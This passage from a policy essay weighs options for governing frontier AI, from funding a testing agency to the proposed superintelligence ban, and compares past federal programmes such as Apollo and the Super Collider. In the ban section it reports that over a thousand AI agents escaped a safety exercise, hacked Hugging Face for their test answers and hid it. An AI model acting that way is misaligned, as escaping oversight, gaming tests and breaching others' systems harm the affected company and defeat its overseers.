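Whether that is right depends on the size of the budget and of the effect. Let *C* be the cost of a measure, *p* the chance that it helps and *B* the benefit if it does. The measure is worth its cost when

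*pB* > *C*

If *p* is 5 per cent, *B* must be more than 20 times the cost. For the measure to repay its cost a thousand times over, *B* must be 20,000 times as large as the cost.

Suppose, for illustration, that a good transition to advanced AI is worth $2,000 trillion more than a bad one, which is over sixty years of American output, and that a successful measure raises the probability of a good one by 1 in 10,000. Then *B* is $200 billion, and a 5 per cent chance of success is worth $10 billion. That is a thousand times CAISI's $10 million budget, as Winter and Bullock say. But a $100 billion programme with the same effect would cost ten times its expected benefit. A large programme might do more good than a small one, but someone has to show that it would, not just that it would have "some positive impact".

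A further difficulty is that many measures would pass this test, including some against pandemics and nuclear war, and a government can't fully fund them all. It has to compare what the next dollar would achieve on each, and a test that nearly everything passes doesn't help with that. Political capital is even scarcer. Winter and Bullock themselves note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so a campaign for one AI bill may use up the time and goodwill that another needs.

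None of this matters much at present budgets. CAISI could grow tenfold and still cost the government only $100 million a year, which would hardly crowd out other spending. The calculation is a good argument for an increase of that kind, but not for unlimited spending.

An agency also can't absorb staff as fast as Congress can appropriate money. A hypothetical office of 50 specialists, in which each experienced person can train one newcomer a year, would have 400 people after three years if nobody left, but about 205 if a fifth of the staff left at the start of each year. A budget for 1,000 people would not change either figure, although higher pay might persuade more of them to stay. Winter and Bullock agree that money is necessary but not sufficient, and call recruiting and keeping talented people the most important part of building capacity. Slow absorption strongly supports their main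 point, that governments should start early, but it does little to justify spending without limit after that.

Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) also calls for rebuilding the government's expertise immediately. Those who want strict rules now can respond that if a competent agency takes years to build, and the technology may advance before it is ready, the public has little protection in the meantime.

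### How new mandates can reduce capacity

Winter and Bullock count a failed measure as wasted money. Jennifer Pahlka, a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center think tank, gives reasons in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (2024) to think that failure can leave an agency worse off than before. She was writing about the government's own use of AI, not about regulating companies, but people who test models for the government must follow the same rules on hiring, buying and security as other officials.

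The main example is FISMA, a federal information security law. It offers a menu of about 300 "controls", or protective measures, and a competent team is supposed to choose the ones that suit its system. Pahlka reports that teams routinely have to apply all 300. Several layers of managers must sign before a team can launch even a simple website. Any one of them can refuse, and most don't know enough to judge which controls matter. Compliance officers can get into trouble for approving a shorter list but not for insisting on the full one. If something goes wrong, nobody will care that the team had good reasons for skipping some controls. The team then spends months or years on a checklist and has less time for the testing that would make the system secure.

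Congress wrote a flexible law, but each layer of the hierarchy interprets it a little more strictly than the last, until the flexibility is gone. Pahlka calls this the cascade of rigidity, and it happens here without anyone being stupid or lazy.

Hiring works in much the same way. In 2017 Jack Cable beat 600 other security researchers in a Pentagon contest to find flaws in its software. The team that ran the contest wanted to hire him, but a personnel officer who didn't recognise the programming tools on his résumé rejected him at the first stage. When the team asked the personnel office to speak to him, the office advised him to sell computers at Best Buy for a few years and reapply. Senior officials had to intervene repeatedly before the Pentagon hired him. The hiring rules come from nineteenth-century reforms against patronage, but they ended up favouring applicants with inside contacts.

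These are anecdotes, and Pahlka doesn't measure how common they are, but they expose a weakness in the case for flexible rules. Winter and Bullock want an agency to define frontier models because it can act faster than a legislature. Pahlka cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that making a rule with public comment takes four years on average. At that speed, an agency's definition would go out of date much as SB 1047's would have. Congress could let the agency skip public comment, but Winter and Bullock concede that this would sacrifice some democratic legitimacy.

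Pahlka recommends finding and removing whatever stops an agency from doing its job. When congressional staff asked how to force one agency to improve, Pahlka found that the agency had almost no freedom to move money between projects, and suggested giving it a more flexible fund. By the same reasoning, a law that gives CAISI ten new duties could leave it less able to test models than a law that gives it one duty, a flexible budget and permission to let engineers choose which engineers to hire.

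### Leaving most oversight to companies, existing law and courts

If new duties make agencies clumsier, a government might do better to assign fewer of them. Adam Thierer, whose case against state ownership appeared earlier, is the best-known advocate of "permissionless innovation" in AI. In Winter and Bullock's account, this lets companies build and release new systems without asking permission first, while the government enforces existing laws and encourages voluntary standards. Fraud committed with an AI model remains illegal, and people injured by a product can sue its maker.

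This policy appeals to states with few specialists because officials don't have to judge models they don't understand. History also offers some support for it. Winter and Bullock reject the policy but acknowledge that heavy regulation made nuclear power uncompetitive, and that air pollution from the fuels used instead has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people.

They answer that nobody wants permissionless innovation in nuclear weapons. If advanced AI has comparable military uses, the government will step in at some point, and it will do so badly if it is unprepared. Thierer's position is consistent for someone who doubts that AI will become that powerful, but it is much harder to hold while expecting transformative AI within a decade.

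Courts are also a form of state capacity, which Besley and Persson call legal capacity, and they too have limits. A lawsuit comes after the harm, and it deters a company only up to the amount the company can pay, which may be a small part of the damage from a very large disaster. Winter and Bullock think liability restrains AI companies, but they doubt that present law gives the companies strong enough reasons to be careful. Private regulators don't remove the need for officials either. The best-developed schemes, one by the policy writer Dean Ball and another by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, depend on a competent public office to license private overseers and dismiss bad ones. The same difficulty arises with private auditors.

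Steven Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution and a former under secretary for science at the Energy Department, reaches a partly similar position through a different argument in *Regulating AI Development* (2026). He does not object to rules on how people use AI in hiring, lending or medicine. The paper is about attempts to control the development of more capable models, and it identifies three problems with them that better drafting cannot remove.

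The first problem is **verification**. Nuclear inspectors can look for reactors, enrichment plants and uranium. But AI models are files that people can copy in seconds, much of the knowledge needed to build them is public, and a data centre that trains a language model looks like one that forecasts the weather. Koonin thinks even biological weapons are easier to police, because firms that make DNA to order can check what their customers ask for.

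This argument is convincing for small models but less so for frontier ones. Koonin writes that a bedroom can be a laboratory, and gives the example of a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) trained on rented machines. A cluster of the size Belfield expects by 2030 would be too large to hide in a bedroom, and an inspector could find it from its power supply. The inspector couldn't tell from outside what the machines were doing, so verification would require access to the building, the computing records or the staff.

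**Self-interest** is a difficulty because governments keep agreements when doing so requires little sacrifice. Koonin points to climate treaties, whose results have fallen far short of their targets, and argues that AI restraint would be harder because it could weaken a country militarily. Open societies would comply visibly, while authoritarian ones could cheat. Koonin concedes that nonproliferation efforts slowed the spread of nuclear weapons where the United States and its allies applied sustained pressure. That success was limited, but slowing a technology would be very useful to someone who mainly wants more time to prepare.

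**Beneficial applications** create the third problem. A country that gives up better AI may lose better cancer diagnosis, new drugs and higher crop yields, whereas one that gives up nuclear weapons loses little that its citizens want. Koonin expects doctors, farmers and programmers to wear down any government that tries to hold AI back for long. In June 2026 he wrote that opposition in the United States was overwhelmingly about how people use AI rather than its development. That description is now out of date, because by September two members of Congress had proposed a bill to stop development itself, though it is a long way from becoming law.

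Koonin's recommendations ask more of the state than Thierer's do. Companies would have to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and open them to a government body in confidence. The government would also pay for defences against AI-enabled attacks and for research into how models work internally, and would seek narrow international agreements, for example on AI that designs biological weapons. Reading the companies' records and noticing what is missing from them takes the kind of skill Winter and Bullock want to build. Koonin differs from Winter and Bullock mainly in treating American leadership in AI as an aim in itself and in being much more doubtful that domestic rules can affect what the rest of the world builds.

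### Forbidding the most dangerous systems now

Supporters of a ban start from the possibility of a permanent mistake. In its strictest form, the precautionary principle forbids an activity until its proponents have shown that it is safe. The European Union uses a milder version, which weighs the drawbacks of regulating against those of not regulating. The argument for the strict version is strongest where the worst outcome is human extinction, because extinction cannot be corrected later and even a small chance of it may outweigh large benefits.

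Winter and Bullock use the same arithmetic to justify almost unlimited spending. They resist applying it to a ban because a ban also risks a very large loss. Advanced AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, and authoritarian states would probably keep developing it anyway. Both replies have some merit, but neither shows that the risks and benefits are equal. If the risks and benefits are as uncertain as Winter and Bullock say, their preference for allowing development rests, as they admit, on the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually turned out well.

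On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which takes the precautionary view. Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, presents the bill as a way to stop companies from building "machines humans cannot control". Sanders's announcement cited a recent incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). Some employees of AI companies support the bill. An engineer at Google DeepMind called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present course (Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*,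 2026).

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill defines this as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could devise a way to wipe out humanity or leave it powerless, and then act on it. Developers would also have to suspend work on any system that takes 10^25 or more operations to train, a tenth of California's threshold. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

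*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, makes the department responsible for monitoring frontier systems throughout their lives and for supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty".

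Winter and Bullock would let companies continue while the state catches up, so the public bears the risk if the state is slow. The bill's pause reverses that order by making companies wait, which costs them money if the state is slow. That would give some of the richest firms in the world a strong reason to want a well-staffed regulator quickly, or to press for repeal. The pause would also let any later Congress that dislikes AI prolong it by refusing to pay for the department's staff.

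Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules. Winter and Bullock had already argued in April that people who want a ban should support capacity-building in the meantime, since they can get it sooner. Casar now talks of a "skinny bill" that would target only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs better AI, and hopes some Republicans might back it.

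### Whether a ban needs less expertise

A ban seems to suit a state with few experts because enforcing it takes less judgement than licensing. Officials only have to decide whether a company has done what the law forbids. Under a licensing system, they must decide whether each new model is safe enough, which is a hard scientific question. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Senator Josh Hawley introduced, would give the Energy Department a programme to evaluate advanced AI in this way.

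The comparison works only if AI has something like a speed camera, which depends on what the law forbids. In March 2026, Sanders proposed a much cruder rule in the U.S. Senate. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress had passed AI safeguards. Comparing it with the parts of the superintelligence bill shows how the need for expertise grows as rules become less crude.

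| What the law forbids | What an enforcer has to detect | Who could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Building new data centres | Construction work and large power connections | Building inspectors |
| Training with 10^25 operations or more | How many chips ran, how fast and for how long | Auditors with access to computing records |
| A system that can automate AI research | What an unreleased model can do | Specialist testers inside the company |
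| A system that could disempower humanity | An ability that no one has yet seen in full | Specialist testers, with no known case to compare |

Checking the limit on training mostly requires counting operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 operations a second reaches 10^25 operations in about 29 days, so an auditor with honest records could check compliance without knowing how dangerous the model is. A dishonest developer could divide the work among several cloud providers or keep false records. Like California's threshold, the limit also misses later improvements, and better methods may let a smaller run produce a more dangerous model.

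The ban on superintelligence itself needs at least as much expertise as licensing. Testers have to find out what a model can do, including what it doesn't readily show, and the Hugging Face incident suggests that they can't rely on models to reveal this. They also have to finish testing before the system is complete, because a ban that takes effect after someone has built a superintelligence may come too late.

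The bill deals with timing by also banning "precursor" traits, any one of which would make a system illegal. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen quotes the bill's definition of a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, beginning with the capacity to automate AI research or "greatly accelerate" it. Its sponsors have said that current models can already automate research and break into computers, another listed trait. Schlangen concludes that by their own account the bill would outlaw leading companies' current models.

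If Schlangen is right, the ban is easy to enforce because officials would assume that every frontier model is illegal. It would also stop a great deal of useful and so far harmless work. A court might read the traits more narrowly, to cover only models that are close to superintelligence. The ban would then block much less of that work, but prosecutors would need expert testers to prove a case. A government can therefore manage with less expertise by banning more than it needs to, but society loses the benefits of the additional work it bans.

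Supporters of a ban can fairly reply that enforcement doesn't depend on inspectors alone. Deterrence is roughly the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty, so a 20-year prison sentence can make up for a rather small chance. The ban also covers people who fund or possess a forbidden system, and it applies to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. A trillion-dollar company has lawyers, lenders and thousands of employees who would not want to take part in a serious crime, and one of them might report it. These risks are probably enough to stop open work at large American companies.

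Recent experience supports this. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, reports that US government action took two of the country's most capable models offline worldwide for 18 days in June. So the state can already stop a known product from a known company. Rasser complains that it has too few options between doing nothing and shutting a model down, which is also an argument for more capacity. A developer abroad, or one working in secret, would be much harder to stop. The bill relies on diplomacy and export controls to deal with foreign developers, and Koonin's doubts about verification and self-interest apply in full to that approach. Samm Sacks, an expert on US-China technology, made a related point about hacking in Capelouto (2026), *Why we can’t rely on governments to handle AI safety*: "cyber vulnerabilities don't map neatly onto state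 borders".

### The facts behind the disagreement

Some of this dispute is about values, such as how much risk to accept for how much benefit, but much of it is about facts that people could find out.

Winter and Bullock's plan works if a government can build a competent agency before AI becomes dangerous enough to need strict control. Reason reports that in November 2026 the testing organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period ending in October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If this continues, it strengthens the case for acting before the agency exists, although speed on well-specified tasks may not carry over to the messier work that most research involves.

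As long as training a frontier model takes a huge cluster, a government with access to a few dozen sites could enforce a limit on training. If a small company could train one in secret on rented machines, Koonin would be right about verification, and both a ban and a licensing system would mostly bind the companies that chose to obey.

The effect of a pause on security also depends on how far behind foreign developers are and whether they would slow down if American companies did. A one-year pause does little harm to security if the nearest rival is two years behind, but a great deal if the rival is three months behind. Nobody has tested whether China would match an American pause. Koonin's historical examples give reason to doubt that it would, but they aren't proof.

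Thierer's approach depends most on the kind of harm that comes first. Courts and companies can learn from many small accidents, as they did with cars, but not from one too large to compensate or reverse. All sides need to know whether money and freedom from procedure would bring specialists into government. If an office with both still couldn't recruit them, Winter and Bullock's plan would fail at its most important step, and so would Koonin's confidential records and the department that Sanders and Casar want to decide when the pause ends.

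## What earlier public technology programmes cost, and what made them possible

The American government has several times funded a large, technically new project and had it working within a few years. Advocates of a public AI programme usually cite the Manhattan Project and Apollo as evidence that it could do so again. Sceptics reply that the country had little debt and a trusting public at the time of those projects. These claims are easier to check than most in this field because records of the costs, votes and many opinion polls survive.

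*The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Congressional Research Service, 2009) was written when some members of Congress wanted a "New Manhattan Project" for energy. It puts the cost of the atomic bomb at $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, and of Apollo at $19.4 billion from 1960 to 1973. Each took about 0.4 per cent of GDP in its most expensive year. Federal research on energy technology grew quickly after the oil embargo of 1973, but took only about 0.1 per cent of GDP at its peak. It cost more in total than either of the others, $118 billion in 2008 dollars, because it ran for 35 years.

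Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas, in 1993 after its estimated cost had doubled. Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between the health and defence departments, began paying for Covid-19 vaccines in 2020, when debt was high and public confidence in government was low.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Super Collider | Warp Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
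| Cost in money of the time | $2.2 billion | $19.4–25.8 billion | Over $2 billion spent, of $11 billion or more | At least $20 billion by March 2021 |
| Cost in 2025 dollars | About $40 billion | Up to about $250 billion | About $4.5 billion spent | About $25 billion |
| Peak year, share of GDP | 0.4% | 0.4% | About 0.01% | About 0.06% |
| Peak year, share of federal spending | 1% | 2.2% | About 0.04% | About 0.2% |
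| Federal debt, share of GDP | About 45% in 1942, 106% in 1946 | About 45% in 1960, 25% in 1973 | Just under 50% | About 100% |
| Who held the expertise | Physicists and industrial firms | NASA and its contractors | University physicists | Drug companies |
| How officials dealt with Congress | Told it almost nothing | Cited Soviet rivalry and padded the estimate | Left out known costs and promised foreign money | Used broad emergency funds |

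The 2025 figures use consumer prices, and debt means what the federal government owed to lenders outside government. The shares for the two later programmes are rough. The Super Collider shares use President Clinton's request of $640 million for 1994, which Rezendes (1993) reported to Congress for the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion*. The Warp Speed shares use the roughly $13 billion that the government had committed to six drug companies by the end of 2020, according to GAO's *The Funding*.

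### Why published shares of GDP differ

*Are We Being Railroaded by AI?* (Tunguz, 2025), an investor's comparison of AI spending with earlier booms, puts peak-year spending at 0.9 per cent of GDP for the Manhattan Project and 0.7 per cent for Apollo. Both figures appear too high. The $36 billion it lists for the Manhattan Project in 1945 matches the cost of the whole project in today's money, as given in TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo, the ISS* (2026), so the 0.9 per cent appears to come from dividing several years' costs by one year's GDP. The Apollo figure seems to include the rest of NASA. CBS News' *Apollo 11* reports that NASA took roughly 4.4 per cent of the federal budget in 1966, which is twice the Congressional Research Service's figure for Apollo alone.

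Spread over five years, the Manhattan Project cost about 0.2 per cent of GDP a year, so three quite different percentages describe the same $2 billion or so. The peak year is the most useful for judging whether a government can afford a programme, because that is when the programme competes hardest with the rest of the budget. It is a poor guide to the total cost, however. Chessen and Martell's $100 billion a year, for example, matches the peaks, but Apollo's average year cost less than half as much as its most expensive one.

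The Congressional Research Service dates the Manhattan Project's peak to 1946, but Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* dates it to 1944. The peak-year percentages fit 1944 better. If the project took 1 per cent of federal spending and 0.4 per cent of GDP, federal spending must have been about 40 per cent of GDP. Defence spending alone exceeded that share in 1943 and 1944, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending?* (2020), but by 1946 the troops were going home and spending had fallen steeply.

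Estimates of Apollo's price in today's money vary even more. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* arrives at $25.8 billion in money of the time, mostly because it adds $5.2 billion for ground facilities, salaries and overhead. Adjusted with an index of aerospace costs, that total becomes $309 billion in 2025 dollars. CBS News quotes another calculation by the same society, which finds that the same share of the economy in 2019 would have been $702 billion. The lower figure is better for estimating what a similar programme would cost, and the higher one for judging how heavy the burden was. AI companies may spend more dollars than NASA ever did, but the United States was much poorer when it paid for Apollo.

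### Debt and the deficit

Of the four programmes, only Apollo fits the idea that low debt made them possible. Federal debt fell steadily as a share of GDP during Apollo, but it more than doubled during the Manhattan Project, reaching a record 106 per cent in 1946. The bomb added little to that rise because it was a small part of wartime spending. Brookings puts its cost at $20 billion in 1996 dollars, against $64 billion for tanks and about $3.3 trillion for the whole war. Debt was about as large as the economy when Congress paid for Warp Speed. It was less than half the size of the economy when Congress cancelled the Super Collider, yet that programme's opponents talked about debt the most.

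House members who opposed the Superconducting Super Collider worried about the yearly deficit. *Selections from House Debate on Superconducting Super Collider Funding* (1993), from the American Institute of Physics, records what members said that June. Jim Slattery, who wrote the amendment to end the project, said that such costs would matter less without a $300 billion deficit. Fred Upton called the collider "a want, not a need" and complained that the country was going into debt at a billion dollars a day. The $640 million requested for 1994 equalled about 15 hours of borrowing at that rate.

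Cancelling the collider could therefore barely reduce the deficit, but it could show voters that Congress was serious. "We have become a symbol for cutting the budget deficit," a spokesman for the collider's laboratory said, according to AIP's *Looking Back* (1993). In the House, 81 of the 113 first-term members who voted on the collider voted against it. The spokesman thought it was big enough to attract attention but too small for its jobs to protect it. Congress kept the space station, which had many of the same problems but supported more jobs in more places.

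Even fewer jobs depend on CAISI, which leaves it with less protection from cuts, though its $10 million is too little to make it a good symbol of government spending. A small budget doesn't guarantee its survival, and cutting it wouldn't necessarily free money for what its critics prefer. Some physicists opposed the Super Collider because they thought it took money from other research, but the American Physical Society's *October 1993* reports that cancelling it did not lead to more funding for other areas of physics.

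None of the four programmes shows that a heavily indebted government can pay for a programme as large as Apollo in peacetime. The Manhattan Project was a wartime programme. Warp Speed's share of the economy was about a seventh of Apollo's, and it was funded during an emergency in which Congress was already spending trillions.

### How officials dealt with Congress

The Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking about the Manhattan Project or visiting its sites, and almost none of them knew enough about it to object. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding without knowing what it was for. The original estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, and the final cost was about fifteen times as much over a somewhat longer period.

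NASA had to ask for its money in public, and Congress first funded Apollo in 1961, after the Soviet Union had put a man into space. James Webb, who ran NASA, expected the sense of crisis to fade. According to *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, he tried without much success to commit presidents and Congress to long-term support. He also raised the cost estimates as far as he could, so that NASA could finish even if it received less than it asked for. Congress did grow uneasy as NASA's budget passed $5 billion in 1964, according to Scientific American, because Democrats wanted more for social programmes and Republicans wanted a smaller budget. NASA did not get all it requested in the later 1960s, but by then it had done much of the expensive development. Spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing.

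The Energy Department estimated the cost of the Super Collider at $5.3 billion in 1987 and $8.25 billion in 1991. Rezendes found that the second estimate left out $1.2 billion in known costs, including $543 million for the detectors needed to record collisions. The department replied that it had always left such costs out. It was also counting on $1.7 billion from foreign governments, but had received about $15 million by December 1992. The main contractor, a non-profit group of universities, had access to the physicists it needed but had no accounting system suited to a project of this size. The system its contract required produced its first monthly report in December 1992, and the figures were still inaccurate six months later.

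In 1993 the government planned to lower the project's annual funding and finish three years late. This would add between $1.6 billion and $2.4 billion to the total cost, because salaries, overhead and inflation would continue during the delay. The laboratory calculated that it could never finish on $550 million a year or less, because these running costs would consume most of the money after 2000. An Energy Department official objected that managers could reorganise the work to suit a smaller budget, and the project director partly agreed.

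Large technical projects can need a minimum amount of money each year as well as in total, and yearly appropriations don't guarantee it. Slow funding doesn't always end a project. NASA's current Moon programme, Artemis, will have spent roughly $105 billion by its first landing, compared with $290 billion for Apollo after adjusting for inflation, according to *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026). But Artemis's competitors are governments, whereas a public AI project would have to keep up with companies that can raise money whenever investors are willing.

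The House voted 282 to 143 on 19 October 1993 to end the Super Collider (AIP's *House Vote on Termination of the SSC*, 1993, lists the supporters). The project's allies on the appropriations committees had tried to keep its critics out of the final negotiations over the bill, which made other members angrier. The bookkeeping is probably the most relevant part of this history for a supervisor of AI, whose work few legislators understand, because members who couldn't judge the physics could still tell whether officials knew what they were spending.

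Congress paid for Warp Speed mainly through emergency relief laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Domestic Funding for COVID-19 Vaccines* (2021) describes over $50 billion in funding for a broad set of medical purposes. Most of it was not tied to a particular product and was available until September 2024. At least $23.2 billion was for BARDA, the health department's office for developing and buying emergency medicines. Officials could therefore commit large sums to several vaccines without asking Congress to approve each one.

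They also avoided much of the usual contracting procedure. About $8.8 billion of the first $13 billion went through "other transaction agreements", which are generally exempt from federal procurement law. GAO notes that these agreements can attract companies that don't normally work for the government, but may reduce accountability and transparency. They offer something close to the freedom Pahlka wants for agencies. Warp Speed is good evidence that such freedom can help, but weaker evidence that Congress would grant it without an emergency.

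### What the public thought

Apollo was much less popular at the time than people now remember. Launius (2003), in *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight*, collected surveys from the period and found that a majority of Americans thought it worth the cost only in July 1969, the month of the first landing, when 53 per cent did. Throughout the 1960s, between 45 and 60 per cent thought that the government was spending too much on space. Even after the landing, in a Harris poll of April 1970 that The New Atlantis quotes, 39 per cent thought that reaching the Moon had been worth $4 billion a year for nine years, and 56 per cent thought it had not.

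Most of these polls mentioned the price, which probably lowered support. In May 1961 the Moon programme appeared to be twice as popular when Gallup left the price out. But in July 1967 more people opposed it than supported it, even when the question didn't mention the price. Rivalry with the Soviet Union seems to have influenced politicians more than voters. In 1964 only 26 per cent of respondents wanted the country to "go all out" to reach the Moon first.

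These polls don't entirely refute the claim that Apollo depended on trust, because people can dislike a programme and still trust the government that runs it. Americans trusted the federal government more in the early 1960s than they do now, which may have made them more willing to tolerate a project they wouldn't have chosen. Launius describes the public mood as "general acquiescence". The Manhattan Project didn't need even acquiescence, because the public didn't know about it, although leaders could count on public support for the war.

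Warp Speed is a better test, because it took place when trust was low. Low trust did not stop officials from signing contracts or companies from developing vaccines. Regulators authorised the first two vaccines in December 2020, and by September 2021 the government had acquired over 673 million doses, according to GAO's *HHS and DOD Transitioned Vaccine Responsibilities to HHS* (2022). Persuading people to take the vaccines was harder. Congress gave the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention $1 billion to build confidence in vaccines, yet the Congressional Research Service reported in November 2021 that a significant percentage of the population was still unvaccinated. Distrust was an important reason, though not the only one.

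A government can therefore build or buy a technology without much public trust, but it needs more trust when people have to cooperate. Training a frontier model is mostly a matter of building or buying, while persuading people to act on an official warning about a model requires their cooperation.

### A clear goal, an end date and one buyer

The Congressional Research Service offers a better explanation than debt or trust, comparing the programmes by how threatening the problem seemed, how clear the goal was and who would use the result. The Manhattan Project had to produce a bomb, and Apollo had to land people on the Moon and bring them back, so anyone could tell whether they had succeeded. Energy research was supposed to diversify supplies, protect the environment and produce commercially competitive technologies, and progress towards one aim could set back another.

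Warp Speed's goal was also easy to check. The programme needed enough vaccine for the American public, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already had legal criteria for authorising vaccines, so officials did not have to define success while they were funding the work.

The successful programmes also ended. The Manhattan Project closed in 1946, and the two departments behind Warp Speed agreed to dissolve their partnership by the end of 2021. NASA's 1973 budget proposal stated that Apollo had met its objectives and that "FY 1974 funding is not required". Governments can borrow to fund a temporary programme because it adds to the debt for only a few years, but a permanent programme needs a permanent share of revenue.

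The government was the only buyer of atomic bombs and Moon landings, so neither had to make a profit, whereas energy technologies did. Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980 to support large projects that industry considered too risky, but the corporation closed in 1986, partly because energy prices had fallen. A fall in market prices could not have ended Apollo in the same way. The government also had few private rivals, since no company was building an atomic bomb in 1942 or selling trips to the Moon in 1961. When Warp Speed began, companies were developing their own vaccines, but the programme worked with them and promised to buy what they made.

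The Super Collider does not fit this explanation well. It had a well-defined goal, a planned completion date, a government paying most of the bill and no private competitor, but it still failed. It was not a response to a threat. GAO's *Superconducting Super Collider Cost and Schedule* (1993) expected no direct national security benefit from it, and AIP doubted that many members of Congress could have explained what it was for. Its completion date also slipped from 1996 to 1999 and then to about 2003. A clear goal makes a programme easier to manage and defend, but legislators still need a reason to want it.

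Frontier AI may well pose the kind of threat that helped make earlier programmes possible, but it fits the rest of the pattern badly. "Reach AGI first" is a less definite goal than landing on the Moon, because people disagree about what would count as AGI. Businesses and consumers buy much of what AI companies sell. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are expected to spend around $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to an estimate quoted by TechRadar. A government laboratory would have to compete with them for chips, electricity and staff, unless the state used legal powers to get priority. Some narrower projects would fit the pattern better, such as building a secure computing centre of a stated size by a stated date for the government's own use.

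Supervision has no end date, since there will be new models to test for as long as companies make them. Its closest precedent here is energy research, which cost an average of about $3 billion a year in 2008 dollars. That precedent is less encouraging than Apollo, but Congress did fund the research for decades, although it steadily cut funding for most of the programmes in the 1980s, when energy seemed less urgent.

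### What public money bought besides the product

Much of the knowledge behind the atomic bomb came from outside government. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, shows that some 80 per cent of the money went on plants to produce the uranium and plutonium, and about 4 per cent went to Los Alamos, the laboratory whose physicists popular accounts dwell on. Officials paid for several production methods at once because they did not know which would work best. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

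At the end of the war the government owned the plants and the laboratory, and the people who understood them worked for it directly or under contract. In 1946 Congress created the civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to take them over. For the next eight years private companies could not own nuclear fuel or the plants that produced it. In 1954 Congress allowed companies to build reactors under licence from the AEC, which had been running reactors for years and had staff with experience that a new regulator would have found very hard to hire.

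But the AEC had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it. Critics thought it was too lenient towards an industry it wanted to see grow. This is close to regulatory capture, except that the conflict was part of the AEC's legal mandate. In 1974 Congress divided the AEC's work between the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and a research agency that later became part of the Energy Department. Government shareholdings in AI companies would create a similar conflict.

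NASA shows how useful it is to have experts in place before politicians need them. It was considering a lunar landing by 1959 and began concept studies in 1960. When President Kennedy asked in April 1961 whether the United States had a chance of beating the Soviet Union to the Moon, NASA could answer quickly and with some confidence, as The Planetary Society recounts. Besley and Persson's model describes this kind of early investment.

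This kind of expertise doesn't always require a huge programme. ARPANET, the Defense Department network that grew into the internet, began in 1969 with four university computers. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, argues that it gave the state lasting influence over the technology. Public agencies set the research agenda and defined the protocols, the common rules computers use to exchange data. When companies arrived in large numbers in the 1990s, they had to build on those rules. In AI, by contrast, companies built the foundations. Kim thinks governments can therefore no longer see where the technology is going and have lost much of their influence over it.

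The argument about knowledge is stronger than the one about control. The internet's protocols spread largely because anyone can build on them, and they gave the American government little power over the search engines and social networks that came later. In 2016 the government gave up its formal oversight of the internet's system of names and addresses. Although private companies dominate AI, governments can still gain some knowledge of it by hiring people from industry and testing finished models. But they usually get involved after companies have made the most important design choices.

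Funding a technology programme doesn't always give a government lasting expertise. The Energy Department paid for most of the Super Collider but depended on its contractor to find out what the project cost. Warp Speed bought its vaccines from companies that kept much of the knowledge of how to make them. In January 2022, just after the Warp Speed partnership had dissolved, GAO reported that the health department had assessed its workforce's skills but had no strategy for dealing with the gaps. The department disagreed with GAO's recommendation on this. The official plan for learning from Warp Speed also left out the vaccine companies, which had done most of the technical work.

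The AEC and ARPANET had more lasting effects because public officials took part in technical decisions and the institutions kept operating after the first product worked. Most federal spending on AI has not been organised this way, since contracts and grants can support good research without teaching officials how to judge a frontier model. A testing office teaches officials more per dollar because its staff examine the models directly.

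Kim proposes that governments set the terms on which AI enters society without trying to build it, as they did with genetically modified crops in the 1990s. Governments decided which organisms could enter the food supply, how to assess the risks and who had to demonstrate safety. That put much of the cost on the companies, but officials still had to judge the evidence. In the United States, the FDA, the Agriculture Department and the Environmental Protection Agency did that work. They had spent decades assessing foods, plants and pesticides, but no agency has comparable experience with frontier AI.

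## Whether today's public budgets leave room for a large AI programme

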